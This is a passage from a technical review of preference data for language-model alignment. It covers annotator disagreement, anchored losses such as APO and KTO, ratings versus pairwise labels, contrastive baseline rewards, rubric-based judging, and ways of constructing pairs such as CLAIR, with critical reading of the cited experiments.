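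Average safety rates can suggest substantial disagreement where the preference data contain none, as in Meta's safety data. According to the Llama 2 report, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Overall, 65% of chosen responses and 47% of rejected responses were therefore safe. If the safety of the two responses in a pair were independent, these averages would imply that 51% of pairs differed in safety and that annotators chose the safe response in 68% of those. In fact, only 18% differed, and the safe response was always the chosen one because Meta had excluded every pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.

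A small average effect can mean that annotators don't care about a feature or that their opposing preferences cancel out. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that make a recommendation depend on the user's circumstances win only about 1 percentage point more often than other answers. Movva and colleagues predicted choices in this dataset better when they gave individual annotators their own weights for subjective features, so some of its averages do hide lasting differences between annotators.

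A simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows how strong preferences can cancel out when pooled. It uses two imaginary coffee drinkers who each strongly prefer a different temperature. Their pooled choices are close to 50–50 over a wide range of temperatures, and a model fitted to those choices describes neither drinker. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave which label, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably recover how much preferences vary between users.

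Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish the overall preference on a pair, the persistent disagreement between people, and the share of people whose real answer is neither option. Anonymous forced choices determine only the overall preference. Adding repeated labels from the same annotators reveals persistent disagreement, and adding an option to abstain reveals the share whose real answer is neither. The researchers tested these results only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions.

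To see why repeats help, let annotator $i$ pick the supporting answer with probability $p_i$ each time, and let $\mu$ be the average of these probabilities. If the two choices are independent given $p_i$, the share of repeated labels that match is

$$1 - 2\mu(1-\mu) + 2\,\text{Var}(p_i)$$

With $\mu = 0.6$, this gives the table's 52% if all annotators have the same probability and its 100% if nobody changes their answer. If 20% firmly prefer support and the other 80% have no preference and guess, the overall preference and the match rate are both 60%. An "I can't say" option would identify the 80% directly if they used it. People may remember their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

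### Which measurement to take first

Before paying for labels, developers should count the pairs whose responses differ in the target behaviour. They can run a classifier on both responses or use Movva and colleagues' method for finding a dataset's measurable preferences. If few pairs differ, developers should build more that do, because even perfectly consistent labels on the existing pairs would provide little information about the behaviour.

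If enough pairs differ, developers can next have several annotators label a sample of them, with an option to abstain, and show the same annotators some of those pairs again a few days later with the two responses in the opposite order. If annotators often abstain or contradict themselves, developers can clarify the instructions, check for inattention or treat the pairs as ties. Sharper contrast may also help if the responses differ in a way that annotators care about.

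When people make the same choices on seeing a comparison again but disagree with one another, sharper contrast between the responses is the wrong remedy. Developers should check that everyone understood the instructions in the same way, then either decide whose preferences the model should follow or use a training method that allows for more than one set of preferences.

Most public datasets don't allow all these checks. Zhang and colleagues count one annotator per prompt in HH-RLHF and PRISM, so these datasets can't be used to check whether two people would agree on the same pair. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, enough to measure agreement between people. Developers will usually have to collect repeated labels themselves to measure consistency.

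## Anchoring preferences to a fixed reference

A pair can have clear contrast and a reliable label even if neither answer is good enough to imitate. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues illustrate this with scores out of ten. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset tend to score 8 and the rejected ones 6, while the model in training already scores 9. Every label is correct, but making the chosen answers more likely makes the model worse. This can easily happen when developers reuse old data. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the team wanted to improve.

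A model that scores 5 would benefit from the same pairs. The labels are the same in both cases, so the missing information has to come from an anchor, a fixed point outside the pair. Some training losses include an anchor that determines whether each answer becomes more or less likely than it was before training. But a loss doesn't measure quality, so developers still have to find out whether the chosen answers are better than the model's own. Ratings, baseline answers and written criteria can help.

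### Losses that fix the direction of training

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores $s_\theta$ of the chosen and rejected responses, $s_w$ and $s_l$, so it doesn't determine whether each score rises or falls. Both scores start at zero. A difference of 2 could mean that the chosen response's score rose and the rejected one's fell, that both rose, or that both fell.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, adds terms that depend on a single score. It has two main versions:

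$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers the probability of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's probability more. The table gives each loss (lower is better) for three outcomes with the same score difference.

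| Outcome | $s_w$ | $s_l$ | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both up | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Both down | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO's loss is the same for these three outcomes, although the resulting models are very different. With a beta of 0.1, a score of 1 means that the response has become about 22,000 times as likely as before.

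At the start of APO-down training, the loss's two terms push the chosen response's score in opposite directions with equal force, so only the rejected response's score changes. As the gap between the two scores widens, the logistic function flattens and the second term's push weakens, so the first term begins to lower the chosen score. If training could adjust the two scores independently, the chosen score would end up roughly half as far below zero as the rejected one.

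APO-zero suits data whose chosen answers are better than the model's own, and APO-down suits data whose chosen answers are worse. The team's experiments, described in the next section, mostly support this. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down afterward, so which method it resembles can depend on when developers stop training.

Lowering the probability of both answers is also risky, because the lost probability moves to other answers and the pair doesn't determine which ones. Ideally it moves to the model's own, better answers, but in the displacement experiments described earlier, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning. Because a dataset can contain some chosen answers that are better than the model's own and some that aren't, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing the version of the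 loss for that pair accordingly, but they leave this to future work.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a moving anchor. It takes its name from the psychologists behind prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs no pairs, only single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026) writes out its loss, which in the notation used here is

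$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(s_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(s_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers compensate for having many more desirable answers than undesirable ones, or the reverse. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the reference point $z_0$ as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. This divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so a desirable answer has to gain more probability than the policy's typical answer has gained. Calculating it exactly would take a lot of computation, so developers estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and they hold the estimate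 fixed during each update.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also write a version of KTO for pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(s_w - \beta z_0) - \sigma(\beta z_0 - s_l)$$

At the start of training, $z_0$ is zero and the paired KTO loss equals the APO-zero loss minus 1, so the two losses push the model in the same direction. As the policy moves away from the reference model, $z_0$ grows. The chosen score then has to rise above $z_0$, while the rejected score only has to stay below it and can therefore also be positive. Paired KTO therefore carries the same risk as APO-zero when the model is already better than the chosen answers.

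Neither anchor resolves conflicting labels. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ and the rest prefer $b$. *KTO* (2024) works out the loss for this case. With equal weights $\lambda$, and with $u$ standing for an answer's score minus $\beta z_0$, it is

$$\lambda + \lambda(2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_b) - \sigma(u_a)\big)$$

For any majority, however slim, this expression keeps falling as $a$ becomes more likely and $b$ less likely, so it has no minimum short of certainty. A 51–49 split pushes the model in the same direction as a 99–1 split, but with one forty-ninth of the force. The same calculation for APO-zero gives the same expression apart from the constants. On disputed pairs, DPO stops short of certainty because its loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals $p$.

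Anchored losses such as APO-zero react more mildly than DPO to a single wrong label. Suppose a label marks the worse answer as chosen, but the policy has learned from other data to score that answer −2 and the better one 2. DPO's weight on this pair has risen from 0.5 to 0.98, while APO-zero's weight on each answer has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Ratings on a fixed scale

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that labels recording only which answer is better can't always identify the best policy, no matter how many pairs developers collect. For example, one model might write better poems while another gives better medical advice. Two developers could label every pair identically but want different models, because one of them cares more about medicine. To choose between the models, they need to know how much better each answer is, on a scale that means the same thing across prompts.

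Ratings can provide a fixed scale. A regression reward model minimises the squared error $(r_\phi(x,y)-q)^2$, where $q$ is the annotator's rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding a constant to every fitted score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but increases the squared error, so the ratings determine the zero point.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, the dataset had 7,118 pairs. The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as reward models and tested them on RewardBench.

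| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Pairs, with each loss multiplied by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then pairs weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. With 2,985 test items, a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance.

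RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't measure the benefit of an anchor. The comparison does suggest that training on ratings reduces ranking accuracy little or not at all. The advantage of ratings is that each score can be interpreted without comparing it to another. The regression model's predictions typically fall between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every training example below 3. The most accurate model was also trained on ratings first, but its scores were no longer anchored after the second stage on pairs and a further step that exaggerated the resulting change in the weights. They ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and were comparable only within a prompt.

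Pairwise comparisons might still capture differences that a five-point scale misses. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed an overall preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. But much of this could be guesswork. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, and the overall preference is the rounded average of the three most similar labels out of three to five. If three people each guess which answer is slightly better, all three match a quarter of the time, and if five people guess, at least three always match.

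The agreement figures have a similar weakness. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.878 after the team kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where those labels still differed widely, and removed pairs with no overall preference. Selecting labels because they agree is bound to raise agreement. The filtered figure for helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer2 was 0.791, but comparing the two filtered figures doesn't settle whether people agree more on ratings or on comparisons.

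The main objection to ratings is that people use scales differently from one another and, as the repeated ratings in PRISM showed, from one occasion to the next. Suppose Ana would rate two answers 8 and 6, and Ben, who is stricter, would rate them 5 and 3. They agree about which is better and by how much. But if Ben rates only the better answer and Ana only the worse one, the better answer gets a 5 and the worse one a 6. Having one person compare both answers avoids this problem, since any constant strictness cancels out.

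Developers can avoid most of the damage by using comparisons to rank answers and ratings only to estimate their general level. To choose between APO-zero and APO-down, for instance, they only need to know whether the chosen answers are better than the model's on average. Even if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 400 ratings for each set of answers give a standard error of 0.14 for the difference between the averages, so a true gap of 1 point would be easy to detect. The same people should rate both sets, shuffled together, because averaging doesn't remove the error that arises when one set is rated more strictly than the other.

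Wang and colleagues also gave their annotators a simpler anchor, an option to mark both answers as invalid when they were too bad to compare. This option distinguishes pairs with a good winner from pairs in which both answers are bad, without requiring annotators to use a rating scale.

### Subtracting the score of a baseline answer

Developers can also compare each new answer with answers they already have. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample up to five answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning begins. They score these baseline answers with the reward model and store the results. During PPO, each new answer earns its own score minus the average baseline score:

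$$r_{\text{RL}}(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_\phi\big(x, y_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

If the baseline answers average 9, a new answer that scores 8 earns −1 instead of 8.

Subtracting the baseline can help only by changing the path that training takes, because the baseline is a constant for each prompt, and the first section showed that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. PPO already subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which a second network produces. Where that estimate is poor, training on an easy prompt where every answer scores highly can reinforce mediocre answers along with good ones. Subtracting a stored baseline corrects for this directly. GRPO subtracts the average score of the current group of answers, but that average rises as the policy improves, whereas the stored baseline stays at the level of the starting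 model.

The team also scaled the new reward to keep its running average equal to that of the original reward. This changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which could explain some of the difference in results.

Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes training more robust to a faulty reward model. A simple version of the argument uses rewards of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. Let $c_0$ be the share of bad answers that the reward model wrongly accepts and $c_1$ the share of good answers that it wrongly turns down. If new answers are good with probability $p$, their average reward is $c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,p$. If baseline answers are good with probability $p_b$ and the error rates are the same for them, subtracting their average reward leaves

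$$(1-c_0-c_1)(p-p_b)$$

The subtraction cancels the constant $c_0$, so a prompt on which the reward model often accepts bad answers no longer looks like one on which the policy is doing well. The remaining factor shrinks the reward on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, just as random label errors shrink score differences. The ordinary reward already shrinks the difference between any two answers by the same factor, so the subtraction only removes the offset. If $c_0 + c_1$ exceeds 1, because the reward model is wrong more often than right, bad answers still receive higher rewards than good ones on average.

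The paper's theorem instead multiplies $1-c_0-c_1$ by the probability that the new and baseline rewards differ and by $2p-1$. As stated, it can't hold in general. If the reward model makes no errors, new answers are good 40% of the time and independent baseline answers are good 20% of the time, the average contrastive reward is 0.2, but the theorem gives −0.09. The paper's claim that the method gives less weight to difficult tasks depends on the factor $2p-1$, so it lacks support.

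The experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the answers, and three people judged the cases where it called a tie or changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. On prompts about harmlessness, PPO with contrastive rewards won 32% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 15%. On a second safety dataset it won 37% and lost 31%, a gap that could be due to chance. For helpfulness, the paper reports a lead of 23 points in one place and 18.5 in another, and its percentages for summaries add up to 103%. In a separate test with a Mistral model, jailbreak attacks succeeded 4% of the time after training with contrastive rewards and 12% after ordinary PPO.

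A single sampled baseline answer may be unusually good or bad for its prompt, which adds noise. Averaging over several answers reduces this noise. The lead over PPO on helpfulness was 3 points with one baseline answer per prompt, 15 with three and 18.5 with five.

Subtracting the reward of the starting model's answer doesn't help when that model is bad at the task. If all its answers tell users to stop their blood pressure medicine, a slightly more cautious version of the same advice earns a positive reward. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the answers, so the best policy is no worse than it would have been otherwise, but a positive reward doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. Developers could store expert answers as the baseline instead. Shen and colleagues propose repeating the process with the trained policy as the new baseline, which raises the standard but still ties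 it to what the model can do.

### Written criteria

A written criterion can set a standard that doesn't depend on any model's answers. For the medicine question, one criterion might be, "Does the answer tell the user to keep taking the medicine until they have spoken to a doctor?" A rubric is a list of such criteria. People and AI judges who use the same rubric answer the same questions, so they should disagree less about what "better" means.

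Rubrics seem to bring AI judges somewhat closer to people. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which uses questions from 75 academic fields, a judge can match experts at most 84% of the time because the experts sometimes disagree with one another. The best judge fell 12.7 points short of human agreement without a rubric and 9.6 points short with one.

How much a rubric helps depends heavily on who writes it. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 preference pairs. The experts saw only the user's request, not the answers. AI judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

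| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Average of all seven judges | 50.4% | 56.2% | 82.6% |

The first column is low because the researchers selected pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one or more neatly formatted. On ordinary pairs, judges would make fewer mistakes for a rubric to correct. The gap between the last two columns is more informative because both use the same pairs and judges. Sampling more rubrics from a model didn't close that gap. Even the best automatic method recovered only 54% of the experts' criteria, and most model-written criteria matched none of the experts'.

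In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric requires an answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic, so it favors the honest answer with a limited scope. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, and it favors the answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Either rubric would produce consistent labels, but the two sets of labels would be opposite.

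The most serious objection to written rules is that they move the disagreement from the people who label to the people who write them. For *RubricBench*, for example, two annotators drafted each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the criteria the annotators agreed on and removing those that seemed subjective or ambiguous. This works for code and instructions, but on a question such as abortion, the criteria the reviewer removes may be the ones that decide which answer people prefer.

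Judges can also agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges apply existing rubrics, then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify only the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On a dataset of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Clarifying the same number of other clauses produced almost none of the gain in agreement among the judges. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose by a clear margin.

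The human experts in that study had worked from the original wording. If the editing model resolved an ambiguity differently from the experts, the clearer wording would make the judges agree less with the experts. Dropping contested criteria may work better than rewriting them. Han and Kim cite a method called CalibratedRubric, which removes items on which AI judges disagree and which raised agreement with human labels on a legal benchmark.

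The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores did so only 54.2% of the time. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

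Much of that lead may come from length, because the better answers were also longer. After regenerating the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons would be at roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' uncorrected figure. But if thorough legal work needs more words, as it may, the correction also removes some real quality.

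The rubrics also often lacked contrast. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse answers earned the same points. A criterion that both answers satisfy can be correct and important without helping to tell them apart. It still confirms that both answers meet the standard, which a pairwise preference never does.

The form of the rubric can also affect how closely AI judges agree with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares judging an answer as a whole with scoring it criterion by criterion. In one of three sets of results, the rank correlation between people and AI judges was at most 0.40 when people judged the whole answer and the AI scored by criterion, but at least 0.54 when people scored by criterion and the AI judged the whole answer. In the other two sets, the correlations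 for these two arrangements differed by less than 0.01.

Yang and colleagues suggest keeping rubrics, but using them to guide annotators' comparisons instead of adding up the points. A rubric shows which criteria each answer met, while a comparison records only which answer won, so someone who disagrees with a rubric score can find the criterion responsible and argue about it. Developers can at least measure disagreement among rubric writers before training begins by having several people independently draft criteria for the same request. Criteria that appear in only some of the drafts show where a single writer would have decided for everyone else.

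## Constructing pairs with a controlled difference

When both responses in a pair satisfy the criterion that matters, neither a rubric nor a label can separate them on it. Developers who generate their own responses can avoid this by making the two differ on that criterion. They can do this in several ways, each of which leaves something else uncontrolled.

### Where the difference comes from

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR) along with their anchored losses. In CLAIR, the model being trained answers a prompt and a stronger model revises the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one, so nobody has to judge the pair. The stronger model is told to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying every part that needs no correction.

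In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct counts two Paris restaurants, then three a line later. GPT-4 Turbo keeps the outline and corrects the first count, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on even this pair can therefore learn from more than the correction.

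Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed another method in 2023, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), which uses opposed instructions. A model answers each prompt twice, once with an instruction encouraging it to follow a principle such as harmlessness and once with an instruction encouraging it to break that principle. The instruction determines the label, as it does for the opposed-stance pairs described earlier. The label is wrong if the model ignores its instructions, and the two answers can still differ in length or tone.

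Developers can also sample several answers, score them with a reward model or an AI judge, and pair a high scorer with a low one. This method needs no special prompts, but the pairs reflect whatever the scorer rewards.

The cheapest method takes the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, without judging either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when imitating the better answer would make it worse. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The Allen Institute for AI then used the idea for Olmo 3, pairing answers from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. However, the smaller model may give the better answer to any given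 prompt.

### The CLAIR experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether revision helps by building four datasets from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the revisions and made the new judgments.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
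| On-policy, judged | The better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy, judged | The better of two answers from other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | A stronger model's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

After the team removed badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, 29,000 to 32,000 pairs remained in each set. The authors consider CLAIR's lead on the two similarity measures wide, but pairs of Llama's own answers score nearly as well. An edit distance of 1,108 characters, roughly 200 words, is also much larger than the two-word difference in the medicine example.

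They trained on each dataset with five methods: DPO, the paired version of KTO, SFT on the chosen responses, APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero raises the probability of chosen responses, while APO-down lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. Each run made 18 passes through the data, and after each pass they tested the model on MixEval-Hard, which draws questions with known answers from other benchmarks. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the 988 questions of the June 2024 version, about 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the change in points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

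| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 (−1.68) | +2.15 (+0.79) | +0.65 (−0.91) | +7.65 (+2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| On-policy, judged | +4.00 (+0.56) | +2.45 (−0.51) | +0.65 (−0.91) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +3.65 (+1.60) |
| Off-policy, judged | +1.10 (−0.74) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.95 (−1.63) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +2.70 (+0.64) |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.20 (−5.21) | +2.45 (+0.49) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

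The SFT column contains errors. Two rows are identical, and in a third the best checkpoint is worse than the average.

CLAIR with APO-zero produced the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. With DPO, the CLAIR pairs gained at most 0.55 points, while the judged pairs of Llama's own answers gained 4.00. Of the five methods, only APO-zero produced a better best checkpoint with CLAIR pairs than with the judged pairs. In this experiment, clearer contrast helped only when the objective suited the data. APO-zero suits preferred answers that are better than what the model would write, as a stronger model's revisions usually are for Llama.

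The comparison between CLAIR and the stronger-preferred pairs is the best evidence that contrast itself matters. In both datasets, a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones, but CLAIR's chosen responses are revisions of Llama's answers. If anything, the stronger model's own answers should be better than its revisions. Yet with APO-zero, the best checkpoint gained 7.65 points after training on the revisions and lost 1.70 after training on the stronger model's own answers.

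### How much depends on the best checkpoint

The 7.65-point gain is the best of 18 results, and the team used the test questions to pick the best checkpoint. On 988 questions, a score near 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If 18 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Gains in the CLAIR run with APO-zero averaged 2.93 points with a standard deviation of 1.98, so chance variation around that average could have produced a best gain of about 6.5 points.

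On a second version of the test, from August 2024 and with different questions, the best gain from CLAIR with APO-zero was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for the judged on-policy pairs with the same loss. CLAIR's lead had shrunk from 3.00 points to 0.60. DPO on CLAIR did far better than in June, gaining 5.05 points, but still slightly less than the 5.20 it gained on the judged pairs. DPO on the stronger-preferred pairs again lowered the score, by 3.10 points even at its best checkpoint.

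Averages over all the checkpoints are steadier. When each dataset is used with the loss that gave it the highest average, CLAIR led the judged on-policy pairs by 1.33 points in both June and August. This is a more believable estimate of what revision added than the headline figure, although it still rests on one training run per combination. APO-zero's advantage over DPO on the CLAIR pairs was larger but less stable, at 4.61 points in June and 1.62 in August.

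The improvement also varied by question type. Trivia questions account for about 4 of the 7.65 points, as the score on 267 of them rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On 231 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much trivia from 29,000 revised answers on general topics, so it may have learned to answer more directly or more completely. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares whole answers, the judged on-policy pairs produced a best gain of 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR.

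### When the label gives away the author

The stronger-preferred pairs probably failed because which model wrote an answer always determined its label. A model can lower the loss on such pairs by changing any of its own habits, such as how it opens an answer or lays it out. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the probabilities of held-out responses changed in much the same way during training on these pairs as during training on CLAIR. A developer watching those probabilities couldn't have told that one model was improving and the other was getting worse.

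He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of authorship more directly in *AIR*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 that had gone through SFT but no preference training. For each prompt, they paired one of the model's own answers with an answer from another model. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks.

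| Which answer wins | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either | 29.39 |
| Always the model's own | 23.37 |
| Always the other model's | 15.88 |
| No preference training | 16.87 |

He and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial signs of authorship instead of quality. They call the third result a "catastrophic alignment collapse", which overstates it, because the model missed the gain that mixed pairs would have brought but ended only slightly below its starting point. CLAIR also takes every chosen response from another model, but each one is a revision that copies much of the original, so it contains fewer signs of who wrote it.

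A similar design can work if developers keep replacing the rejected responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and kept a fixed set of high-quality chosen responses, but sampled the rejected ones from the model as it trained. With UltraFeedback prompts, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.7% to 37.6%.

The mathematics explains why this is safer. When beta is small, the weight on each pair stays close to one half, so the average step that DPO takes is proportional to

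$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses. The second term equals the sum of $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over all responses. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero. What remains is the step that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would take, and Pan and colleagues show that the next correction acts as a penalty for leaving the reference model.

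Their experiments support this. Plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%, close to the 37.6% for DPO. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%. If the rejected responses come from a fixed batch, the second term is zero only at the start. Training then keeps lowering the probability of responses that the model no longer gives, which may be why He and colleagues got such a different result. The two teams also used different chosen responses.

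### Changing the instruction instead of the answers

Copying most of the text is one way to stop irrelevant differences from predicting the label. Another is to use the same two answers twice, with opposite labels. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewriting the instruction.

Suppose an instruction has six requirements, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. Counting requirements favors the first answer 4 to 3, but training on that label also teaches the model to neglect E and F. Huang and colleagues therefore reverse the requirements that the first answer failed. If E limited the answer to fewer than 200 words, the new version requires at least 200. The first answer then meets all six requirements and the second meets only D, so the gap grows from one requirement to five.

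They then make a second pair by rewriting the instruction to suit the other answer, so each answer is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other. Length, headings or one author's style can't predict both labels, so the model has to use the instruction. This should also help with the weakness described earlier, in which reward models' scores depend little on the question.

After training on 5,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed every requirement in 70.9% of instructions on SysBench, a test with long conversations. With DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, it reached 66.7%. Reversal may not account for the whole improvement, because the new loss also sets a larger target score difference for pairs that differ on more requirements.

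Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements can't be reversed. Reversing others would be unwise. For example, a developer who wants safe medical advice would have to train the model to tell users to stop taking their medicine whenever an instruction called for it.

### How large the difference should be

Researchers disagree about how different the two answers in a pair should be. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe some who maximise the gap in quality and others who prefer fine distinctions. The four experiments below compare smaller and larger differences.

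| Study | What the difference measures | Small difference | Middle | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward scores among one model's answers | 34.6% (one standard deviation) | 48.2% (four) | About 45% (highest and lowest of 200) |
| He and colleagues | Points from an AI judge on a scale from 0 to 9 | 1.29 points below the middle group (a gap of 1) | Best (2 or 3) | 5.42 points below the middle group (4 or more) |
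| Huang and colleagues | Number of requirements on which the answers differ | 67.7% (1) | 70.3% (2) | 69.9% (3 or more) |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward scores, with the same chosen answers | 28.4% (1.34 points) | – | 29.2% (4.51 points) |

The figures for the first and last studies are win rates on AlpacaEval. Those for He and colleagues are averages over several benchmarks, and those for Huang and colleagues are the share of SysBench instructions the model followed in full.

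Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used the model in training to generate 200 answers to each prompt. They picked seven of these at fixed points in the distribution of reward scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best pairing usually combined the answers two standard deviations above and two below the mean. The 34.6% in the table comes from pairing the answer two standard deviations above the mean with the answer one above.

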